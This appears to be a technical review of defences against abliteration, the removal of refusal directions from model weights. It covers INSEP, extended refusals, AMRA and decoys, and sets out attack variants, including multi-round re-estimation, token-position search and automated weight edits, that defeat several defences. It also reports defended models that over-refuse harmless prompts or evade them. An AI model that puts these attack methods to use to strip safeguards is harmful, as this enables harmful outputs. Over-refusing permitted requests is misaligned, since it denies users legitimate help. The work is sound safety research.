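Suppose the vector for "I" is (4, 0), the vector for "Sorry" is (0, 4), and Wp is (1, 1) for every prompt. A refusal that begins with "I" then pushes the activation by (3, −1), and one that begins with "Sorry" pushes it by (−1, 3). If all refusals begin with "I", the pushes lie along a single direction and their stable rank is 1. If half begin with "Sorry", the stable rank rises to 1.25.

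The balance of openings matters as much as their number. Labunets shows that the stable rank of the first tokens, before the model's vectors are included, is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. Four equally common openings give a stable rank of 4, but ten give only 2 if one of them starts half of the refusals. Adding a few rare variants to a dataset full of "I'm sorry" will therefore barely raise the stable rank. The gradients can also be more concentrated than the tokens. In the example, two balanced openings gave 1.25 rather than 2 because every gradient contains the same Wp.

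Labunets tested this explanation on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with 16 layers. For each prompt separately, Labunets made a tiny training step towards a refusal and measured how the activation moved. In the middle layers, the average movement was along the refusal direction. Steps towards random English words, or towards the answers the model gave after ablation, moved the activations the opposite way. The movements and the differences between harmful and harmless activations both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

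The main axis of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56 at layer 7, so other influences must shape the direction too. The derivation covers only the first token and only supervised training on written refusals. OLMo also went through preference and reinforcement learning, and ablation had a larger effect after those stages than before.

### How much varied openings help

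To test whether varied openings make ablation less effective, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals were short and used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets trained a separate model for each number of openings and stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the models were comparable before the attack.

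With more openings, the stable rank rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the models through training. At its most effective, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with eight openings and by 37.5 points with 16. If these rates cover the same 40 questions, the difference is seven refusals. Ablation became less effective in both models as training continued, so comparing models stopped at different stages could be misleading.

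A second experiment left the model unchanged and compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts. Sets whose reference refusals had more varied openings also had higher stable ranks, and ablation removed fewer refusals on those sets. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts also differed between sets, and more varied prompts can raise the stable rank by themselves.

The attack removed only one direction, although Labunets estimated that direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, an attacker may only have to remove all three. Labunets calls varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence, but they are easy to add to other training because the developer only has to rewrite the start of each refusal.

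### Extended refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to give extended refusals, which contain a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical explanation. When asked how to fake the sender of an email, for example, a trained model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and describes the harm phishing causes.

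They used GPT-4o to write such refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and fine-tuned three models on the combined set. They then estimated a new refusal direction at every layer and candidate token position of each trained model. For the attack, they kept the direction that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent. The table gives results before and after ablation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

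| Model | Refusals, original model | Refusals, extended | MMLU, extended | Perplexity, extended | Coherence, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 | 100% → 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 | 100% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 | 100% → 96.2% |

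Ablation lowered the refusal rate by almost 80 percentage points in the original models and by less than 10 in the extended-refusal models. Before any attack, the extended-refusal training reduced performance only slightly, lowering MMLU by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raising perplexity by 2.1 to 2.6. Abu Shairah and colleagues found larger losses when they ablated the trained models, which leaves an attacker with a damaged model that still refuses.

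The exact refusal rates depend on the judge. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so nonsense could count as a refusal. On Llama-2, 10.9% of answers were incoherent after ablation. Even if all of these counted as refusals, about 82% of answers would still be coherent and safe. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the refusal rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 89.3% instead of 96.7%. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report over-refusal, which matters because the method adds thousands of refusals to the training data.

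They also don't compare extended refusals with short refusals to the same prompts. Some of the protection could come from the extra refusal training, although ordinary refusal training barely helped against ablation when Yu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B. Extended refusals also begin with words about the topic, so their openings vary much more than those of refusals that start with "I'm sorry". Comparing short refusals that have varied openings with long refusals that have identical ones would show whether length adds anything.

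### Did the signal spread out, or move?

Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation shortened this distance by 38% in the original model but by only 13% in the extended-refusal model.

However, the distance doesn't explain refusal very well. After ablation, the extended-refusal version of Llama-2 had a smaller distance than the original (61.0 versus 83.3) but refused far more harmful requests (92.7% versus 20.7%). The smaller change under ablation is better evidence for spreading, but it would also occur if the attack had removed the wrong direction.

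The attack reads activations just before the answer begins. At that point an ordinary model is about to write "I'm sorry", but an extended-refusal model is about to write a neutral overview and may not prepare its refusal until a paragraph later. Brugere and colleagues describe extended-refusal training as dispersing refusal across token positions, and note that its tests used only the standard estimate. An attacker could collect activations at the end of the overview, where the explicit refusal starts. A developer who relies on extended refusals should try this attack before release.

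### INSEP's measure of separability

INSEP, the defence by Brugere and colleagues, fine-tunes the model until harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction that an attacker would compute. This targets the attacker's estimate more directly than changing the refusal texts does.

At each layer, INSEP takes the activations of a set of harmful prompts U and a set of harmless prompts S at the final prompt token. It computes their difference in means, scaled to unit length, and measures how far each activation extends along it. Call this projection p. The separability is

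d = (mean_U(p) − mean_S(p))² / (var_U(p) + var_S(p))

Suppose two harmful prompts have projections of 4 and 6, and two harmless ones have 0 and 2. The means are 5 and 1, and each group has a variance of 1, so d = 4² / (1 + 1) = 8. Training might change the projections to 1 and 5 for the harmful prompts and 0 and 4 for the harmless ones. The means are now 3 and 2, and both variances are 4, so d = 1² / (4 + 4) = 0.125. With the means closer and the variances larger, a projection of 4 or 5 no longer identifies a harmful prompt with any confidence.

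Making all the model's activations smaller doesn't lower d, because halving every projection divides both the numerator and denominator by four. INSEP also recomputes the direction for every batch, as an attacker would after each update.

Brugere and colleagues found that 150 training steps on Llama-3.2-1B reduced the gap between the means at layer 8 from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33, averaged over four runs. Training for six times as long had little further effect.

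### Choosing the hardest prompts

An attacker can choose which prompts to average, so INSEP searches for the sets of prompts that would give the attacker the clearest signal. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random.
2. Rescale the activations so that their spread is equal in every direction, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average.
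4. Select the 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts that are most separable along this axis.
5. Compute the separability of the selected prompts at each layer, and update the model to reduce it.

The search has to fix a direction before it selects prompts. Otherwise, because an activation has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred prompts, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly by chance.

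Once the prompts are sorted along the axis, the best set of 64 in each class is always a consecutive run, because replacing a prompt inside the run with one outside it would add more to the spread than to the gap. Each class has only 65 such runs, so the search compares 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs instead of trying all of the roughly 10³⁷ possible sets per class.

By default, the loss uses only the layer with the highest separability at that step. Once training has reduced separability in that layer, the loss switches to the layer that now has the highest. Brugere and colleagues took 1,627 harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench and expanded them to 5,056 by paraphrasing them and translating them into other languages and back. The harmless prompts are ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

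### Keeping refusal and normal answers

Low separability alone would be easy to achieve by ruining the model. INSEP's full loss therefore contains three terms that preserve behaviour:

L = λ_d · d(θ)/d(θ₀) + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P

The first term is the current separability divided by its value before training. R is low when the model gives a high probability to the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and C is low when it gives a high probability to the original model's answers to harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues leave out harmful prompts that the original model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so training doesn't copy its mistakes. P trains the model to refuse even after a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", drawn afresh each time from a pool of 86. The λ coefficients are 4, 4, 2 and 2. Training updates only a small set of added parameters.

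Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B several times, leaving out a different part of the method each time. The table shows the results after ordinary difference-in-means ablation, except for the last two columns, which describe the models before the attack. Harm is scored from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harm after ablation | Harmless prompts refused | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 5.1% | 98.7% |
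| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 6.7% | 99.5% |
| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.110 | 6.6% | 98.6% |
| Without the separability term | 0.381 | 4.8% | 99.2% |
| Without the refusal term | 0.263 | 6.3% | 98.5% |
| Without the compliant-opening term | 0.270 | 5.9% | 98.9% |
| Without the harmless-answer term | 0.030 | 29.2% | 57.7% |

The separability term reduced harm the most, but even without it, harm was less than half the original level. Training the model to refuse, including after a compliant opening, evidently protects it considerably by itself. Searching for the hardest prompts helped less than the term that uses those prompts. The last row has the lowest harm score only because the model had stopped answering properly, which the harmless-answer term is meant to prevent.

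### Why INSEP doesn't delete the concept

Some existing methods remove a concept from a model's activations. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. LEACE makes a single small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. Either could stop an attacker from estimating a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but later layers would lose the same information. A model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart has to answer both or refuse both.

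INSEP makes harmful and harmless prompts hard to separate using the difference in means, but other methods can still separate them. Suppose an activation has two entries, and harmful prompts exceed harmless ones by 0.2 on average in both. Across prompts, the first entry has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference in means weights the entries equally, so the noise in the first obscures the signal. A classifier that accounts for the noise would rely on the second entry, where the gap is ten standard deviations wide.

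Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B are consistent with this. The projection onto the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.997 before training and 0.488 afterwards, which is about chance. A linear classifier that accounts for the spread in each direction still scored 0.999.

An attacker might therefore ablate the direction that this better classifier uses. When Brugere and colleagues tried this, the harm score was only 0.036, about the same as for the ordinary attack. On the undefended model, ablating the classifier's direction also gave a lower harm score (0.40) than ablating the difference in means (0.54). A direction can separate the prompts almost perfectly without controlling refusal. Brugere and colleagues think this one reflects what the prompts are about, because it already separates them at the first layer, before the model could have processed refusal.

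Brugere and colleagues don't identify what mediates refusal in the trained model, so an attacker may still find it. INSEP reduces separability along one direction at a time. They suggest reducing it along several directions together, but haven't tested this. They also haven't tested INSEP against an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a new refusal direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models.

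### AMRA: moving the signal to random aliases

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents AMRA, a method that hides the refusal direction without fine-tuning. AMRA edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they express refusal in a random direction, then corrects the matrices that read from the stream.

For one refusal direction r of unit length and one random vector a, called an alias, the edit changes a matrix's output o to

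o' = o − r(r·o) + a(r·o)

The first two terms are ordinary directional ablation, and the third adds the removed amount back along the alias. With o = (5, 2, 0), r = (1, 0, 0) and a = (0.1, −0.2, 1), the dot product r·o is 5 and the new output is (0.5, 1, 5). Most of the refusal signal has moved from the first entry to the third.

Later layers still read it from the first entry, so AMRA runs a set of prompts through the model with and without the edits and records the inputs to each reading matrix. It then adjusts each matrix so the edited input produces nearly the original output. The correction covers only the directions in which the edited inputs are largest, so some noise remains.

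Truong describes the aliases as having low variance, with entries typically about 0.025. But a vector with 4,096 such entries, as in Llama-3-8B, has a length of about 1.6, so the alias isn't weaker than the original direction. The main advantage of aliases may be that each edited matrix can have a different one. An attacker who averages activations at one layer would then find a mixture of aliases, and removing that mixture from every matrix would remove only part of each alias. Truong doesn't test this explanation.

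The results use a refusal score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. The score isn't a percentage and can be negative.

| Model | Undefended, before → after ablation | AMRA, before → after ablation | Gain after ablation | GSM8K, undefended → AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 → 5.69 | 10.24 → 7.85 | 2.16 | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 → −16.01 | 7.20 → −1.31 | 14.70 | 56.2% → 33.6% |

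The gain on Gemma looks much larger partly because ablation lowered its score much more. AMRA reduced the drop caused by ablation by 45% on Llama and 63% on Gemma. Gemma's score under ablation was still negative with AMRA, and Truong acknowledges that the attack partly succeeds. Gemma also lost two-fifths of its score on school mathematics, probably because its edits replaced four directions per matrix instead of one.

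Truong tested only one kind of attack, and chose AMRA's settings partly by how well the model refused after an attack. The published rate of harmful answers is just 2% even for the undefended Gemma, so the published rates seem to describe models without ablation and can't show how well AMRA works. In the shared comparison by Brugere and colleagues, AMRA sometimes kept harm low by degrading the model's text.

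Like every defence that changes the weights, AMRA is only useful before a model's first release. If the original weights are already public, an attacker can ablate those instead.

### Decoy signals

Another approach plants a false refusal direction for the attacker to find. Brugere and colleagues describe Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), released in September 2026, which adds a strong artificial signal to some of the model's neurons. The attacker's averaged estimate of the refusal direction then points towards the decoy, and ablating it leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. They also list Bait-and-Recover, another 2026 defence, which poisons the internal refusal signal. Both defences appeared too late for Brugere and colleagues to include in their comparison. Any decoy could be tested by removing it, estimating the direction again on the edited model, and checking whether the second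 estimate finds the real one.

### Could inseparability blind a latent guard?

INSEP may conflict with a latent guard, because the guard relies on a difference between harmful and harmless activations that INSEP trains the model to reduce. This is an inference from how the two methods work, as Brugere and colleagues didn't test a latent guard.

It would be most serious for a guard of the kind that Zhao and colleagues built, which compares a request with the average harmful and the average harmless activation. If the two averages, a and b, have about the same length c, the guard's score for an activation h is approximately

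cos(h, a) − cos(h, b) ≈ h·(a − b) / (c‖h‖)

The vector a − b is the difference in means, so the guard uses the same projection that INSEP reduces to chance, except that the guard divides it by the length of h. A guard of this type that reads the final prompt token would probably stop working.

A trained probe should do better, since a linear classifier still separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. That figure probably overstates what a guard could achieve, because Brugere and colleagues compared harmful requests with Alpaca instructions on unrelated topics, and the classifier may have learned to recognise the topics. A guard also has to distinguish a request for a poison from a question about poison safety.

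Whether the conflict occurs may depend on the token position. INSEP reduces separability at the final prompt token, where refusal is strongest, while Zhao and colleagues' guard reads the last token of the instruction, where harmfulness is strongest. INSEP's loss does not directly remove the difference at the earlier token. Later tokens also get their information about the request from earlier ones through attention, so the model may have to keep the harmfulness signal at the instruction's last token to continue refusing.

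But the two positions share the same weights, so a change made for one can affect the other. There is some evidence that INSEP's effects spread. On Llama-3.2-1B, training at the final token also weakened attacks that took their direction from any of the four tokens before it. When the direction came from the second-to-last token, for example, the harm score fell from 0.763 to 0.128. These are all template tokens, so the result doesn't show what happens at the end of the instruction.

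Brugere and colleagues also trained a version that reduces separability at the last five positions. It better resisted attackers who search those positions, with a worst-case harm score of 0.133 compared with 0.328 for the standard version. Some chat templates place fewer than five tokens between the instruction and the answer, and on models that use them, this version would train directly on the token that the guard reads.

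HARC is probably harder to combine with INSEP, because HARC's loss separates harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction at a template token, while INSEP pulls them together.

A developer who wants both a guard and INSEP should build the guard after INSEP training and measure its detection rate at both tokens, using harmless test prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. A company that hosts a model and also releases its weights can avoid the problem by running the guard on the original model, which outsiders can't edit, and publishing only the version trained with INSEP.

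## Judging resistance to ablation

The developers of these defences mostly chose their own models, attacks and judges, so nobody can rank the methods by their published success rates. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier evaluations and found that no defence against abliteration had been tested against more than one abliteration attack, compared with more than four other defences, or applied to more than five base models. Results for ReFAT, for example, depended heavily on the test. When Yu and colleagues tested it, ablation succeeded on 10% to 21% of requests, but in the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, ReFAT models gave more harmful answers on average than models with no defence.

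### What a fair test needs

An attack can test a defence only if it works on the undefended model. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary difference-in-means ablation gave harm scores of only 0.121 on undefended Gemma-2-2B and 0.097 on undefended Phi-4. An automated search over many possible weight edits gave 0.847 and 0.840. If Brugere and colleagues had used ordinary ablation alone, almost any defence on these two models would have looked strong.

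The attacker should also estimate the refusal direction on the defended model, and re-estimate it after each removal. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, did this on Llama-3-8B with several defences, including their own decoy method, DDO. In their repeated attack, the attacker removes a direction, computes a new one on the altered model, removes both, and continues for up to eight rounds. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column.

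| Defence | One round of ablation | Automated search | Worst of eight rounds | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

(The 65% is for a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys. The other DDO figures are for a version with one.)

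All four defences looked nearly immune after one round of the attack, but after eight rounds it succeeded on more than half of the requests against each. Muhamed and colleagues also tried simpler weight edits, such as rotating the refusal direction, but ablation succeeded on 68% of requests once the attacker recomputed the direction. An attacker can also search for a direction by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Coalson and Hong use such a search in their training method because earlier work found that it gives better directions, so a test should include it.

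The layer and token position matter as much as the number of rounds. Brugere and colleagues used the attacker's best layer for each defended model. In their main comparison, they read only the final prompt token, but on Llama-3.2-1B they also ran three ablation attacks with the token position selected from the last five. They report the highest harm scores from the three attacks.

| Defence | Final token only | Best of five tokens |
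|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ART | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| INSEP | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The wider search made no difference to the undefended model, where the final token already works well. It removed nearly all the protection provided by representation rerouting (the method behind Circuit Breakers) and most of that provided by ART. A defence tested at only one token may therefore not protect the others.

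A test also needs several types of attack. Brugere and colleagues used five:

- ordinary difference-in-means ablation
- affine editing, which removes the same direction but adds an offset based on harmless prompts, much as the test by Yu and colleagues did
- multi-direction ablation, which removes a set of directions fitted to different groups of harmful prompts
- the automated search over weight edits
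- a supplied opening, which leaves the weights alone.

The ranking of defences depends heavily on which attack a tester picks. Averaged over all the models, LAT had the lowest harm of any defence under affine editing (0.043), but under the automated search its harm was 0.506 and three other defences had lower harm.

Training the defence once isn't enough either, because the result can depend on the random seed. AMRA's overall score on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.416 over three training runs, with a standard error of 0.197. Attack results can also vary. The automated search gave a harm score of 0.847 on undefended Qwen2.5-7B in one published table and 0.678 in another. Brugere and colleagues therefore trained each defence three times on each model and repeated three of the attacks three times on each trained version.

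### How a broken model can look safe

Some of the lowest harm scores in these studies come from models that no one would want to use.

| Defence and model | Harm after attack | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LAT on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.003 | Refused 87% of harmless prompts |
| AMRA on Gemma-2-2B | 0.007 | Gave direct answers 17% of the time |
| Representation rerouting on Mistral-7B | 0.011 | Wrote coherent text 62% of the time |
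| LAT on Yi-1.5-9B | 0.0% | Answered 0.4% of harmless XSTest prompts |

The first three rows come from Brugere and colleagues and the last from Muhamed and colleagues, who report a success rate instead of a score. Judged on harm alone, each of these models would look almost perfectly defended.

The Yi model also shows why one measure of quality isn't enough. It scored 71.3 on MMLU, the same as the undefended model, but 1.00 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10. Its MMLU score didn't drop because the questions are multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option even if it refuses every ordinary request. The Yi model might also have passed a coherence check, since a polite refusal is coherent.

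Evasion is harder to detect. After ART training, Llama-3.2-1B often said it did not understand a request and asked for clarification, even when the request was a harmless question about writing a headline. Its text was coherent and it rarely refused outright, but only 67% of its answers were direct. To test whether the model would help with harmful requests if the conversation continued, Brugere and colleagues took 163 evasive replies to such requests and either asked the model to go on or repeated the request. None of the continuations was harmful, and 159 repeated the earlier reply word for word. The researchers concluded that the evasion was a habit of a degraded model.

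Automated judgements of these behaviours can also be wrong. Brugere and colleagues compared a language-model judge of refusals with a simple search for refusal phrases, and checked the disagreements by hand. On ART's answers, the phrase search was wrong in 173 of 180 disagreements, mostly because it missed evasions. On INSEP's answers, the judge was wrong in 41 of 54, mostly because it counted harmful answers with a warning attached as refusals. A separate classifier scores harm, so miscounting these answers as refusals doesn't lower INSEP's harm score. These errors mean that neither method is reliable enough to use without checking a sample by hand.

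Evaluations should also measure output quality after the attack, as Abu Shairah and colleagues did for extended refusals. Llama-3-8B with ReFAT scored 7.37 on MT-Bench before any attack and 2.46 after one round of the repeated attack by Muhamed and colleagues, so its low attack success rate must come partly from broken answers. That may still be a good outcome for the defender, because the attacker has gained little. But another edit might remove refusal without damaging the model, so the drop in quality is only weak evidence that the defence would resist other attacks.

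A harm score also doesn't show whether a harmful answer would work in practice. *Fool's Gold* proposes a defence that lets attackers remove refusal but makes the model then give them false information. This defence would score badly on every measure in this section even if it worked as intended.

### The shared comparison

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences under the five attacks. The six were ReFAT, ART, AMRA, LAT, representation rerouting and Booster, which was designed against harmful fine-tuning. They used eight base models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. They retrained every defence instead of using released versions, and scored harm on prompts that appeared in no training set.

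They combine the results into one composite score:

composite = (1 − H) × min(C, D, 1 − O) × min(1, M/M₀)

H is the mean harm score over the five attacks. C is the share of answers that are coherent, D is the share that are direct, and O is the over-refusal rate. M is the defended model's MMLU score, and M₀ is the undefended model's. The composite takes the minimum of the three behaviour measures so that a model can't make up for refusing everything by writing fluently. Despite its near-perfect harm score, LAT on Llama-3.2-1B has a composite of only 0.997 × 0.132 × (0.309 / 0.467), or 0.087.

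On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.769, 0.734, 0.604, 0.847 and 0.528, which average 0.696. Its lowest behaviour measure was 0.961, for over-refusal, and its MMLU score had not changed. Its composite is therefore (1 − 0.696) × 0.961, or 0.29. The undefended model had a mean harm of 0.504 and a lowest behaviour measure of 0.949, which give a composite of (1 − 0.504) × 0.949, or 0.47.

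The next table averages the results over the base models. The worst-case composite replaces the mean harm with the highest harm from any attack, and the last column gives the lowest behaviour measure on any one model. AMRA's figures leave out Phi-4 because AMRA's edit doesn't fit that model's architecture.

| Defence | Composite | Worst-case composite | Mean harm | Lowest behaviour measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
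| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0.783 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 0.671 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.170 |

INSEP leads by a wide margin on both composites, especially in the worst case. But on Mistral-7B its composite was 0.629, barely ahead of ART's 0.614, and affine editing still reached a harm score of 0.373. On Phi-4 it refused 22% of harmless prompts, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Multi-direction ablation was the strongest attack against INSEP on four of the eight models, which makes sense for a defence that reduces separability along one direction at a time.

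The worst-case composite is the better guide for an open release, because an attacker who holds the weights can try every attack and keep the best result. Every defence, including ReFAT and AMRA, scores better than the undefended model on this measure. The undefended Qwen2.5-7B has a higher ordinary composite because some attacks hardly worked on it, such as the supplied opening, which had a harm score of 0.101. Under the automated search, the undefended and ReFAT versions both had a harm score of 0.847, and their worst-case composites are almost equal at 0.145 and 0.147.

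The ordinary composite is still useful for a developer who expects attackers of varying skill or wants to know whether a defence made some attacks easier, as ReFAT did.

### Why ReFAT's results disagree

Averaging doesn't fully explain ReFAT's poor result. Its behaviour measures were the best of any defence, so its low composite score comes entirely from harm. Under ordinary ablation alone, all eight ReFAT models had harm scores between 0.527 and 0.819, and five scored higher than their undefended versions. Muhamed and colleagues also tested ReFAT, so results from three groups can be compared on related models. Each cell in the table gives the result without ReFAT, then with it. Figures from Brugere and colleagues are harm scores, and the others are success rates.

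| Model | Tested by | Ordinary ablation | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yu | 53.3% → 10.4% | 10.4% → 7.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Muhamed | 85.1% → 4.4% | 3.8% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Yu | 85.6% → 21.1% | 41.1% → 5.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Muhamed | 86.3% → 57.6% | 40.6% → 41.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Brugere | 0.720 → 0.588 | not reported |
| Gemma-7B | Yu | 92.8% → 18.8% | 28.7% → 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Muhamed | 66.5% → 7.4% | 1.3% → 0.0% |
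| Gemma-2-2B | Brugere | 0.121 → 0.570 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Muhamed | 90.7% → 8.4% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Brugere | 0.647 → 0.582 | not reported |

Muhamed and colleagues, who developed a rival defence, still found that ReFAT greatly reduced the success of ordinary ablation on four of six models, so the original result is not limited to one laboratory. The attack's success rate fell from 84.9% to 0.0% on Yi-1.5-9B, which the table leaves out, but only from 87.0% to 52.9% on GLM-4-9B. On Llama-3-8B, answer quality collapsed, so the 4.4% success rate makes the attacked model appear to refuse more often than it did.

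The judges are unlikely to be the main cause. Yu and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of the same three kinds of judge, and Brugere and colleagues used one of the three. Bias in the judges also wouldn't easily explain why ReFAT scored worse than the undefended model in the same test.

The choice of base model explains some of the difference. None of the three models that Yu and colleagues used is among the eight in the shared comparison, although the comparison includes a newer version of their Mistral-7B. ReFAT's success varied a great deal between models even within a single group's tests. But the results on Mistral differ so much between groups that the choice of model can't explain all of the difference.

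The choice of attack clearly matters on Llama-3-8B, where the same ReFAT model went from 4.4% under ordinary ablation to 85.3% under the automated search. Yu and colleagues didn't run an attack of that kind. Their ablation removes each layer's direction at that layer, which closely resembles what ReFAT does in training. Brugere and colleagues instead take the direction from one well-chosen layer and remove it everywhere. A ReFAT model may resist this less well because its training didn't include it, but nobody has tested the two forms of ablation on the same ReFAT model.

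No code for ReFAT was public, so Brugere and colleagues wrote their own version. Their default settings largely matched the published ones, including the learning rate, removal probability and choice of layers. They later tried 100 other configurations on Qwen2.5-7B. The best raised ReFAT's composite to 0.398, still below the undefended model's 0.503 in that test, so poor settings alone probably don't explain ReFAT's low score.

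Yu and colleagues trained on harmful requests from the Circuit Breakers training set and harmless ones mostly from UltraChat, whereas Brugere and colleagues used BeaverTails for refusals and Alpaca for harmless answers. One result suggests that this training weakened refusal in general. When an attack supplied the opening of the model's answer, ReFAT increased the harm on seven of the eight models, and on Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.101 to 0.528. That attack removes no direction, so a failure to resist ablation can't explain the increase.

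Muhamed and colleagues' results on Mistral suggest the same thing. After their ReFAT training, the model answered 41.5% of harmful requests with no attack, compared with 40.6% before, whereas Yu and colleagues had reduced this figure to 5.8%. A model that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests without an attack can't be expected to refuse them under ablation. The most likely explanation is therefore that ReFAT depends on its training data and implementation more than its short description suggests, and that some of the retrained versions never learned to refuse properly. Measurements of harm without an attack would help to test this conjecture, but Brugere and colleagues don't report them. Running ReFAT on Llama-3-8B in their framework with the original data would be a better test.

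Over-refusal varied just as much. Yu and colleagues found that their ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, but the released version that Muhamed and colleagues tested answered 60.4%. In the shared comparison, ReFAT models refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended models. The three groups have in effect tested different defences under the same name, so a developer who adopts ReFAT has to test the model they train.

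### How far to trust the comparison

Brugere and colleagues designed both the test and INSEP, the defence that scored highest on it. They chose INSEP's training prompts partly by how well it resisted their attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, and they trained it directly against supplied openings, one of the five attacks in the test. To check how much this training helped its score, they left that attack out. INSEP's mean composite fell only from 0.799 to 0.789, and the next best was ART at 0.540, although ART moved slightly ahead on Mistral-7B.

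The other defences ran mostly at their published default settings, which sometimes gave almost no protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, representation rerouting had nearly the same harm scores as the undefended model under every attack. When Brugere and colleagues tuned five of the methods on this model, with the same amount of search for each, most improved.

| Defence | Composite, default | Composite, best after search | Worst-case composite of that version |
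|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.93 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.459 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.73 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.51 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.26 |

The last column applies the worst-case formula to the published harm scores. Apart from AMRA, rerouting gained the most, but ordinary ablation still reached a harm score of 0.824 against it, so it remains vulnerable to that attack despite its high composite. AMRA improved under every attack and refused fewer harmless prompts than at its default settings (16.5% instead of 33%), although its MMLU score was still a tenth below the undefended model's. INSEP's lead is less certain than its best result suggests, because the other two versions the search kept had worst-case composites of about 0.63 and 0.66, below AMRA's. Each version comes from a single training run on one model, so these differences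 could be partly due to chance.

The attacks may also have been weaker against some defences than others. The attacker chose a layer by looking for refusal phrases in the answers. ART's evasive answers rarely contain such phrases, so the attacker had little guidance, and ART's harm scores could be too low. For INSEP, the main concern is that the attack prompts come from the same public datasets as its training prompts. In one check by Brugere and colleagues, using prompts from a different dataset on Llama-3.2-1B, harm was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without it. This is reassuring for ordinary ablation on that model.

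Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five attacks optimises a new direction against the defended model. This is the most serious gap, because INSEP works by spoiling an estimate made from averages, and an optimiser can find a direction without that estimate. The automated search doesn't fill the gap, since it starts from the same difference in means. That may be why its mean harm against INSEP was only 0.081, although it was the strongest attack on every undefended model.

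Brugere and colleagues' separability measurements support their account of how INSEP works, but these were also limited to Llama-3.2-1B. On the undefended model, refusal directions computed from separate sets of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. With INSEP, the average fell to about 0.8, and the length of the difference in means in the middle layers fell from 2.37 to 0.22. An attacker therefore gets a weak estimate of the refusal direction that changes with the choice of prompts. They give no such measurements for the other defences, so it is unclear whether lower separability explains why some defences work better than others.

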